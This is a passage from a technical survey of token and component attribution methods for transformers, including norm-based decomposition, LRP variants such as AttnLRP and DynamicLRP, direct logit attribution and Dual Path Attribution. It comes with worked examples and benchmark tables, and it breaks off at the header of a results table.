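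The rest of the layer then undoes much of the change. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection carries past the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so the original mixture dominates the sum. The next normalization reduces the change further, because its learned scales are small for the few coordinates where the feed-forward networks produce very large values. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 percent of coordinates with the smallest scales (about 8 of the 768 in BERT-base), the average change from the feed-forward network fell from 0.21 to 0.09, and in GPT-2 from 0.15 to 0.02.

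### What this implies for the omission

These results suggest that omitting the feed-forward networks matters less than their two-thirds share of the parameters would imply. When a method only ranks how much each token contributed to a vector within one layer, leaving out the feed-forward network often changes the ranking modestly, and the following steps reverse part of that change. The small gain from adding the network to GlobEnc is consistent with this.

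However, the maps measure contributions by length, while a prediction also depends on their direction. Suppose the residual connection carries $(10, 0)$ from token A, and the feed-forward network adds $(0, 1)$ from token B. By length, A contributes ten times as much as B. But if the output head uses only the second number, the logit comes entirely from B, through the feed-forward network. GlobEnc with the feed-forward network included would not show this, because it uses lengths and leaves out the output head, but DecompX would. This may be why the feed-forward network seemed to matter more in DecompX than in GlobEnc, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

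A feed-forward network can also change what a vector means without changing which token its information comes from. If it converts the representation of "Tokyo" into one that favours "Japan", all of the new vector may still come from "Tokyo". The mixing score would then be zero, even if the prediction were impossible without the network. A low score supports leaving feed-forward networks out of some token maps, but it is weak evidence of how important they are as components.

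Kobayashi and colleagues measured each layer separately, but small changes may also add up across layers, because a shift in one layer alters what later attention heads pass on.

### Layer-wise Integrated Gradients

Suzuki and colleagues return to the single layer with Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (LIG). Instead of a rule for each operation, LIG applies Integrated Gradients to two larger steps:

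- The attention step runs from the token vectors entering the layer to the output of each attention head. It includes the softmax, so a token can get credit for changing the attention weights, which norm-based analysis and DecompX hold fixed.
- The MLP step runs from the head outputs to the vector leaving the layer. Despite its name, it covers the output projection, both residual connections and both normalizations as well as the feed-forward network.

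Integrated Gradients needs a single number to explain, but both steps produce vectors. LIG therefore explains how far the output has moved from its baseline value, measured as the length of the difference. It converts the results into shares that sum to 1 and combines the two steps by adding up the paths through all the heads:

$$\text{share of token } i = \sum_h (\text{share of } i \text{ in head } h) \times (\text{share of head } h \text{ in the output}) .$$

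If two heads have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 in the output, and a token has shares of 0.9 and 0.2 in those heads, the token's combined share is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$.

Suzuki and colleagues checked whether this combination agrees with applying Integrated Gradients to the whole layer at once. They measured the distance between the two lists of shares for BERT-base on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. For scale, two lists that each give all the credit to a different token are about 1.41 apart.

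The result depended heavily on the baseline for the whole-layer calculation. The smallest distance was 0.769 with a baseline of zero vectors and 0.214 with one that replaced every token with a copy of the token at the output position. For the MLP step, switching between the two best baselines changed the distance by about 0.001 at most.

Suzuki and colleagues caution against comparing distances between different whole-layer baselines, and the residual connection is a specific reason not to. With the copied-token baseline, the output position starts at its actual vector and never changes, so its own share is zero by construction. The MLP step also holds the first residual connection fixed, so the two calculations agree partly because both leave out the position's own vector. With the zero baseline, the whole-layer calculation assigns that vector a share, and in BERT the vector is by far the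 largest part of the attention block's output. When Suzuki and colleagues kept the copied-token baseline but estimated the missing share separately, the smallest distance rose to 0.784.

LIG's two steps therefore fit together well for information from other tokens but poorly for information that a position already had. The experiment tests only LIG's internal consistency. Suzuki and colleagues did not remove tokens to check the scores against the model's behaviour. The MLP step also includes so many operations that its shares do not isolate the feed-forward network.

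### Small models and large calculations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX and LIG were all developed on BERT and its close relatives, and the feed-forward mixing study included only two decoders, both small. Modarressi and colleagues wrote that they lacked the resources to evaluate DecompX even on GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the running time of their analysis grew faster with input length in larger models, and concluded that it would require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters.

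The main obstacle is the number of vectors. An ordinary model keeps one vector per position, whereas DecompX keeps one for each pairing of a position with an input token. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each layer holds about 4.1 billion numbers instead of 4.1 million, before the feed-forward network expands them. At two bytes per number, a single layer's vectors take up about 8 gigabytes. A decoder needs only about half as many vectors, because later tokens cannot contribute to earlier positions, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples the total.

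## Passing relevance back through every layer (2022 to 2026)

DecompX's calculation can run backward instead of forward when only one output needs explaining. DecompX treats attention weights, standard deviations and the slopes of its activation lines as constants, which turns the model into a chain of fixed linear steps. Working backward through these steps requires only one number per activation, which avoids the memory problem.

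Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backward from the output through each layer. If it uses the same constants and treats biases the same way as DecompX, the two methods give each token the same score. However, LRP needs a separate backward pass for each output, while DecompX scores the tokens for all classes together.

Extending LRP to a whole transformer took several years. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) passed relevance back only as far as the encoder layer whose heads it scored. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and normalization as the main reasons gradients explain transformers unreliably, and proposed new rules for both. But according to Arras and colleagues, the early implementations, including this one, did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward networks, in particular through their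 activation functions. They date the first implementation for a complete transformer to a 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues.

### Linear layers, activations and normalization

Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, including both matrices of each feed-forward network. If unit $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k$, the usual rule for text models is

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k ,$$

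where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This is Bach and colleagues' proportional rule with the bias included in the denominator. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the bias contributes 1, the unit's value is 3. A relevance of 3 then gives the inputs 3 and −1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias.

An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the output's relevance to that input. Together with the linear rule, this divides a feed-forward unit's output among its inputs in the same proportions as DecompX's line through the origin. Gradient×Input can give considerably different results. For an input of 1, GELU's output is about 0.84 but its slope is about 1.08, so Gradient×Input would assign about 1.08, more than the unit produced.

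Like DecompX, the identity rule also misses tokens that switch a unit off. Biases are another problem, because the linear rule can assign all the relevance to them. It does so in the earlier example of a response that levelled off at 0.5, as Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition did.

Normalization needs a special rule. Ali and colleagues showed that an ordinary linear approximation at the actual input leaves a fraction

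$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z) + \varepsilon}$$

of the relevance with a constant term. Here $\varepsilon$ is the small number inside the normalization layer, typically $10^{-6}$, so with a variance of 1 almost nothing reaches the inputs. This is the same problem that made the gradient-based contributions in the earlier normalization example add up to zero. Their solution is to hold the standard deviation constant, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done in their decomposition. Normalization then becomes a linear layer.

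### Dividing relevance between attention weights and values

The methods differ mainly in how they pass relevance through the product of attention weights and values. Ali and colleagues also hold the attention weights constant, so all the relevance goes to the values. Later papers call this variant CP-LRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the relevance equally between each weight and the value it multiplies.

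Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2:

| Rule | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |

The equal split follows from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Neither factor produces anything without the other, so they share the credit equally. For the whole matrix product, with $o_{ip}$ as the $p$-th number in the head's result at position $i$, AttnLRP gives the attention weight from position $i$ to token $j$

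$$R(\alpha_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\, R(o_{ip}) ,$$

again with a small stabilizer in the denominator. Summing over $i$ instead of $p$ gives the relevance of each number in the value vector.

Chefer and colleagues' CVPR 2021 method also ended up with an equal split, but it stopped at the attention weights to build its map. AttnLRP continues through the softmax to the query-key scores and divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. A token can therefore receive positive or negative relevance for changing where a head attends. Gradient-weighted attention, DecompX and the constant-attention variant of LRP all miss this effect within a layer.

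The same question arises for feed-forward networks with gates. In Llama models, each inner unit multiplies a gate by a second number, and both depend on the input. Achtibat and colleagues again divide the product's relevance equally between the two factors. To extend the constant-attention variant to such models, they hold the gate constant and send all the relevance through the other factor.

### Where the softmax rule loses relevance

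Let $s_j$ be the query-key score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. AttnLRP's softmax rule is

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_m R(\alpha_m)\Big).$$

To continue the example, suppose the head divides its attention equally between one token with a value of 4 and another with a value of 0. The output is still 2. The two attention weights receive relevance 1 and 0. If both query-key scores are 3, the rule gives

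$$3 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 \times (0 - 0.5) = -1.5 .$$

The negative score is reasonable, because the second token draws attention away from the useful one. But the two scores add up to 0, even though the weights received a total relevance of 1. The other 1 went to the first token's value, so only half of the original relevance of 2 continues toward the input.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. A softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ for each token even when every score is zero, so it behaves like a layer with a bias. They attribute the missing relevance to that bias, so they consider the total preserved even though the token scores no longer add up to the logit.

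Forcing the softmax to pass on all the relevance it receives can be much worse. One older approach spreads the missing relevance equally over the attention scores, and another passes each attention weight's relevance straight to its score. Either can assign relevance to a score of zero, which the next rule then divides by. When Achtibat and colleagues explained one answer from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, AttnLRP and the constant-attention variant gave relevance values between −4 and 4. With the two older softmax rules, the values reached about $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

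AttnLRP's rule has a less obvious weakness, because it measures each query-key score against zero. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so shifting both scores equally changes the relevance they get without changing the model's output. If both scores in the example were −3 instead of 3, the attention weights would be the same, but the useful token's score would get a relevance of −1.5 and the other would get 1.5. If both were 0, neither would get any relevance.

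*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection about flat attention. If all the attention scores are large and similar, removing one token could change the output considerably, but the softmax's slope at the current input underestimates that change. In the paper's experiments on BERT, holding the attention weights constant brought LRP's scores closer to the effects of removing single tokens, mostly because of the middle and later layers.

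They also show that the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, if the network computes $2 \times 3$ first, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it computes $3 \times 4$ first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. Setting any number to zero would remove the whole 24.

You and colleagues tested this in a trained model by building two image classifiers with the same weights and outputs. Both used attention without a softmax, which allows the queries, keys and values to be multiplied in either order, and each classifier used a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas Integrated Gradients gave identical scores. Even if an explanation should reflect a network's internal steps, a reader learns nothing about what the model relied on from the order of two multiplications. The same comparison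 is impossible in a standard transformer because the softmax fixes the order.

### How AttnLRP performed in its own tests

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on a vision transformer and three language models. They used 3,200 ImageNet photographs, 4,000 film reviews and 4,000 Wikipedia examples for next-word prediction. They removed inputs in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's logit, where a larger area is better.

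For the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, the evaluation measured how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the annotated answer. This tests whether the explanation is plausible and assumes that the model relied only on the answer itself. The language models were Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mixtral 8x7b (which routes each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks), and Flan-T5-XL (an encoder-decoder model).

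| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TransMM | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
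| LRP, constant attention | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scores best in every column, though it ties with TransMM on Flan-T5-XL. Covering more of the model does not guarantee a better ranking. The constant-attention variant passes relevance through every feed-forward network and TransMM leaves them out, yet TransMM scores better in four of the five columns.

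The large lead on images has little to do with attention. Achtibat and colleagues found that LRP scores for vision transformers were noisy, so in most linear layers they used a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of input $i$ to a unit with a positive value $z$. The input then gets

$$\frac{c_i + \gamma\, c_i^+}{z + \gamma \sum_m c_m^+}\, R .$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output with a relevance of 2, $\gamma = 0$ assigns them relevances of 3 and −1, $\gamma = 1$ assigns 2.4 and −0.4, and a very large $\gamma$ assigns about 2 and 0. Adding this rule to the constant-attention variant raised its image score from 2.53 to 6.06, nearly as high as AttnLRP's 6.19. The results were similar on two larger vision transformers.

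They chose $\gamma$ by searching for the settings that worked best, and they warn that other models may need different settings. The image test removed individual pixels, which may have favoured LRP over methods that give one score to a whole patch.

Another experiment bears directly on feed-forward networks. Achtibat and colleagues began with constant attention weights and constant gates, then introduced AttnLRP's rules one kind of layer at a time:

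| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward networks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| The same and expert routing | – | – | 0.96 |

About half of the improvement on Llama 2 came from the feed-forward gates. On Mixtral, more than half came from the gates and the routing step combined; the routing step uses a softmax to weight the chosen feed-forward networks. These effects are much larger than the small gain Modarressi and colleagues measured when they added the feed-forward network to GlobEnc on BERT, which has no gates.

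Unlike the other experiment, this one compares two ways of dividing relevance, and both versions send it through the feed-forward networks. The results indicate that a poor rule for a gated network can considerably damage a token ranking, but they don't measure the effect of leaving the network out.

### Relevance of single feed-forward neurons

LRP gives a relevance score to every unit it passes through, so one backward pass also identifies which feed-forward neurons contributed to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a language model with ordinary GELU feed-forward networks. Given the words "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". Outside the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle layers.

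One of them, neuron 3948 in layer 17, responded most strongly to sentences about cold temperatures. Its output vector raised the logits of words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". AttnLRP also highlighted the words in those sentences that had activated the neuron. For the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and", where the model predicted "sweets", the most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18. Its output vector raised the logits of words about candy and temptation.

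They then switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the candy neuron, and gave the model "Ice bears live in the". It continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a layer 17 neuron associated with dryness and sand changed the answer to "desert".

These interventions show that the chosen neurons can affect the output, which is evidence that feed-forward networks contribute to such predictions. They are weaker evidence for AttnLRP's ranking, because strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes words about candy would probably produce such words even if it had not mattered to the original prediction. Achtibat and colleagues also gave few examples and did not compare the chosen neurons with ones selected by another method.

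### The same scores from a modified gradient

LRP's rules look unlike ordinary differentiation, but Arras and colleagues prove that Gradient×Input can reproduce them after small changes to the model's code. Linear layers need no change at all. Suppose each unit's relevance is its value times its gradient, $R_k = z_k\,\partial f/\partial z_k$. The chain rule then gives input $i$

$$R_i = a_i \sum_k w_{ik} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\, R_k ,$$

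which is the linear rule with $\varepsilon = 0$.

The nonlinear steps need a way to treat part of a calculation as constant. Programming libraries provide this by detaching a number, which leaves its value unchanged but stops gradients from passing through it. With $\mathrm{const}(\cdot)$ marking a detached quantity, the changes are:

| Step | Rewritten calculation | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
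| Activation function | $x \cdot \mathrm{const}(g(x)/x)$ | Identity rule |
| Normalization | $(z - m(z))\,/\,\mathrm{const}(s(z))$ | Standard deviation held constant |
| Attention weight times value, constant attention | $\mathrm{const}(\alpha)\, v$ | All relevance to the value |
| Attention weight times value, AttnLRP | $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha v + \mathrm{const}(\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha v)$ | Half to each |
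| Softmax, AttnLRP | No change | AttnLRP's softmax rule |

None of these changes affects the model's output. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, if the gradient of the final output with respect to the product is 1, plain Gradient×Input gives the weight $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ and the value $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, for a total of 4, twice the product's relevance of 2. Detaching half of the product halves both gradients, so the weight and the value get 1 each.

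AttnLRP's softmax rule is ordinary Gradient×Input, as the last row of the table shows. It fails to conserve relevance because Gradient×Input attributions need not add up to the output of a nonlinear function.

This approach takes less programming and runs faster. Without it, developers must replace the backward calculation of every layer and choose a stabilizer for every division. Arras and colleagues compared their detached version with LXT, the library that Achtibat and colleagues published with AttnLRP. The detached version was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

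Researchers now also use this form outside language and images. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples to get one score per input.

All versions of LRP take far less computation than removing tokens one at a time and rerunning the model for each. Achtibat and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass when they recompute activations to save memory, though memory use still grows with the square root of the number of layers. In their benchmark, a perturbation method could explain a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with its full context of 4,096 tokens, but LRP needed more memory than their four 40-gigabyte GPUs had.

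### Relevance that belongs to position

Passing relevance back through every layer may still leave some inputs unaccounted for. A transformer also receives information about each token's position, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods ignored this information.

The omission is easy to see in models that add a position vector to each token's embedding. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 3, the matching coordinate of the position vector is 1, and their sum has relevance 4. The linear rule gives 3 to the token and 1 to its position. If a method reports only the token's 3, the scores no longer add up to the total.

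Llama and many other recent models instead use rotary position encoding, which has no position vector at the input. In every layer, they rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so the query-key scores reflect the distance between tokens. Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation as a separate input and give it half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query and key.

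Relevance can reach these rotations only through the attention weights. The constant-attention variant passes no relevance to the queries and keys, so it would give rotary positions a score of zero even if the prediction depended heavily on word order. AttnLRP has the advantage of being able to score these positions, though the scores are also subject to the weaknesses of its softmax rule.

Bakish and colleagues report that their method outperformed AttnLRP on fine-tuned text classifiers, Llama 3 and the vision transformer DeiT. In some cases, positional relevance alone did better than established methods that omit it. Its image heatmaps were less fragmented and covered more of the object.

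The final heatmap adds the positional relevance from all layers to the token's own relevance and discards negative values, so the total is no longer conserved, although the propagation rules were designed to conserve it. Readers also can't tell from the combined score whether a word mattered for its meaning or for its place in the sentence. Keeping the two parts separate would make this clearer.

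### Rules for operations instead of layers

LRP is hard to extend to new architectures because someone has to write rules for each new kind of layer. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) note in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LXT needs a custom copy of every model family it supports. Their framework, DynamicLRP, instead defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning libraries already break every model into such operations to compute gradients, so a new layer needs no new rule if its operations already have rules.

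However, the libraries store only the values that gradients require. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so an addition step stores neither $a$ nor $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP handles this with a mechanism called a promise. The method postpones the division and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance and applies the postponed steps in order, without going through that part of the model again.

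Lee and Millan Arias implemented DynamicLRP rules for 47 operations and tested them on 15 architectures, including the speech model Whisper. The rules covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 operations in these models. On SQuAD v2, the highest-scoring token was correct for 93.70 percent of RoBERTa-large's answers and 95.06 percent of Flan-T5-large's. DynamicLRP also matched a specialized LRP implementation on a vision transformer and slightly exceeded it on VGG, a convolutional network, where the area between the deletion curves was 1.77 against 1.69.

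High coverage means only that a rule exists for each operation, and some of the rules are debatable. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias describe dividing relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R .$$

As with Chefer and colleagues' normalization, the scores stay small, but a block that lowered the sum gets a positive score.

### State-space layers, where there is no attention map

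One of the 15 architectures was Mamba, which replaces attention with a state-space layer. Such a layer reads the sequence in order and keeps a running state $h_t$. In simplified form,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t ,$$

where $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how the new token enters, and $C_t$ how the layer reads its output from the state. Mamba computes these quantities from the input itself, so they differ from token to token. The time needed grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas comparing every pair of tokens in attention takes time proportional to its square.

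The layer never computes an attention map, so rollout and TransMM have no maps to combine. LRP can still pass relevance backward through the recurrence. Suppose $B_t$ and $C_t$ are 1, $A_t$ is 0.5, and the inputs are 4 and then 1. The state is 4 after the first step and $0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3$ after the second. If LRP treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, it splits an output relevance of 3 into 2 for the first token and 1 for the second.

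Holding the factors constant has the same drawback as holding attention weights constant. If the second token had lowered $A_t$ from 1 to 0.5, it would have halved the first token's contribution but received no score for doing so.

*MambaLRP* (2024) adapts LRP to these models by finding the layers where ordinary propagation fails to conserve relevance and changing the rules there. Arras and colleagues note that it takes the same approach, detaching parts of the calculation and then applying Gradient×Input, so it too needs only a modified backward pass.

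## Scoring heads and feed-forward blocks instead of tokens (2021 to 2026)

Direct logit attribution scores components with a simpler calculation than LRP, without tracing the output back to the input. The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer is a running sum of the embedding and the blocks' outputs, so a logit splits into one number per block. This gives each feed-forward network its own score, which gradient-weighted attention maps do not.

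### Dividing a logit among blocks

Let $c$ be the vector that one block adds, $u_w$ the output vector of word $w$, $\gamma$ the learned scale of the final normalization, and $s$ the number that the normalization divides by. The block's score is

$$\frac{\gamma \odot c}{s} \cdot u_w .$$

The divisor $s$ comes from the complete final vector and stays fixed, so the scores of the embedding and all the blocks add up to the logit, apart from biases.

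Suppose a two-layer model completes "The capital of France is". Its final vector is $(2, 2)$, and the normalization divides by the root mean square, which is 2. The output vectors are $(4, 2)$ for "Paris" and $(2, 2)$ for "London", and $\gamma$ is 1 throughout.

| Source | Vector added | "Paris" | "London" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
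| Feed-forward, layer 1 | (2, −1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The second feed-forward network adds 2 to the logits of both "Paris" and "London", so it doesn't change the difference between them. A score for a single logit can therefore exaggerate a block's role in the choice between two words.

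Attention outputs are sums over heads, and feed-forward outputs are sums over inner units, so the same formula can score a single head or unit.

### Feed-forward units as memories

In a 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues examined what feed-forward units output as well as what activates them. For each unit, they ranked every word by the dot product of its output vector with the unit's fixed output vector. They then checked whether the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the text fragment that activated the unit most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess.

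Some units were much more predictive. One unit in layer 15 had "each" as its top word, which was the right continuation for 68 percent of the 50 fragments that activated it most. But a typical fragment activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 units, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's combined top word was not the top word of any single unit. A unit can work like a memory that is triggered by a pattern and promotes certain words, but a layer's output usually combines hundreds of units.

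In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found that the output vectors promote words with similar meanings. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a more grammatical pattern. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with GPT-2's architecture and labelled each feed-forward unit and attention channel (one number in a head's result) by the words it had helped to predict. About 48 percent of these components had a coherent set of words, such as first names or units of measurement, and only 0.1 percent favoured a single word.

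Oskin then deleted components to check the labels. Deleting those that supplied less than 5 percent of a prediction's total lowered its logit by about a third of a point, and deleting those that supplied more than 15 percent lowered it by over two points. The correlation between a component's credit and the effect of deleting it was 0.60.

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the original feed-forward units are almost as easy to interpret as those features.

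### Words a model was told not to use

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used direct logit attribution to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, outputs words it has been instructed not to use. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction forbidding that word. With the instruction, the model's most likely answer still contained the word for 624 prompts.

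The forbidden word began to emerge as a likely answer only in layers 22 to 27. Rana compared the blocks' direct contributions to its logit for prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. These are the averages for layer 27, with the instruction in place:

| | Successes (465 prompts) | Failures (438 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | +9.7 | +12.4 |
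| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The feed-forward contributions differed by 2.7 logits between failures and successes, and the attention contributions differed by 0.4. Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. Attention weights would not have revealed the difference, because at the last position the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention in failures and 1.2 percent in successes.

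This is good evidence that an attention map can miss a large feed-forward contribution, but the size of that contribution is harder to interpret. The figures measure the word's own logit rather than its lead over other words, and the last feed-forward network may have raised the logits of many words at once. Attention in layer 27 also runs before the feed-forward network in that layer, so it may have caused part of the 2.7-logit gap by changing the network's input.

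Rana also replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the run without the instruction. In successes, doing this after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24. In failures, doing it after layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15. Replacing only one attention block's output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The late layers therefore carry the instruction's effect, but Rana did not replace feed-forward outputs separately, so the experiment does not isolate their contribution.

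### Effects that pass through later components

Direct attribution credits a component only for what it adds directly to the output. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies "France" to the last position, and a feed-forward network in layer 10 then adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". The network gets a score of 4 and the head gets 0, even though the network would have added nothing without the head.

Direct credit favours late layers. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the 16 highest-scoring components from the earlier half.

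The scores also don't predict how much the logit will fall when components are removed. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit fell by only 42, 50 or 47 percent of the sum of their scores, because the outputs of the remaining components changed and offset the rest of the expected drop. Removing components also shortens the final vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and every logit grows. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the logit's lead over the highest competing logit.

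### Counting heads or channels

Attention's share of a prediction also depends on what counts as one component. Suppose each of a head's 64 channels adds 0.05 to a logit, and a feed-forward unit adds 0.5. The unit ranks far above any single channel but well below the whole head, which adds 3.2.

Oskin ranked components by direct contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90 percent of their combined contribution to the logit. With single channels, it took 53 components, and attention's share was 27 percent. With whole heads, it took 24, and attention's share was 45 percent. Both figures are correct, so a statement that attention supplies a quarter or a half of a prediction means little unless it gives the unit of counting. Rana's figures avoid this problem because they cover whole blocks.

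How negative contributions are counted matters even more. Oskin's count of 53 uses the signed total, in which opposing contributions cancel. Reaching 90 percent of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971 of the model's 46,080 components.

### ALTI-Logit: a separate share for each feed-forward network

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combined direct logit attribution with a token map. Their method, ALTI-Logit, starts from the same sum but divides each attention block's contribution among the positions $j$ it drew on:

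$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x^{0}_t \cdot u_w + \sum_l \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}_t \cdot u_w + \sum_l \sum_j \mathrm{ATTN}^{(l)}_{t \leftarrow j} \cdot u_w .$$

Here $t$ is the last position, and $u_w$ includes the final normalization. Each position contains a mixture of tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses the layer-by-layer shares from ALTI to trace the attention terms back to the input tokens. Suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit through attention in some layer, and a token makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's. The token then contributes $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$ to the logit through that layer's attention.

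ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward terms any further. As Arras and colleagues write the result, with biases left out,

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} R_{\text{token}} + \sum_l R_{\mathrm{FFN}}^{(l)} = \mathrm{logit}_w .$$

In the earlier "Hong Kong" example, the 4 logits from the feed-forward unit would be credited to the network rather than to "Hong". In Rana's failures, the 12.4 logits from the last feed-forward network would not be divided between the question and the instruction. This is still more informative than a gradient-weighted attention map, because it shows how much of the logit the token scores leave out.

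### Dual Path Attribution for gated networks

DecompX and AttnLRP divide feed-forward contributions among tokens. *Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, ICML 2026) scores tokens, heads and feed-forward units in a single backward pass. A later version of the paper is titled *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.

The method starts with the output vector of the word to explain, which it calls the target $t$. At each block, it works out which direction in the block's input led the block to write toward the target, and adds that direction to the target:

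$$t_{\text{mid}} = t + g_{\mathrm{FFN}}(t), \qquad t_{\text{in}} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\mathrm{ATTN}}(t_{\text{mid}}) .$$

A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target at the point where the component writes. The original target $t$ measures the direct effect, and the added directions measure effects through later blocks. The head that copied "France" would get credit for activating the feed-forward network in layer 10.

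Jantsch and colleagues designed the method for gated feed-forward networks such as Llama's. They give half the weight to the path through the gate, which they call a control path, and half to the path through the number the gate multiplies, which they call a content path. For attention, they give half the weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths.

AttnLRP uses the same proportions, and the method borrows its treatment of the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in their comparison, so their tests cannot show whether the new formulation improves on it.

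They tested component scores on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using a set of factual prompts and a task called indirect object identification. In the latter, a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" should end with "Evelyn". One test removed the top-ranked components first, and the other kept only those components. The scores below are the average probability of the correct word in the second test minus that in the first, as a percentage of the original probability:

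| How components were ranked | Factual prompts | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|
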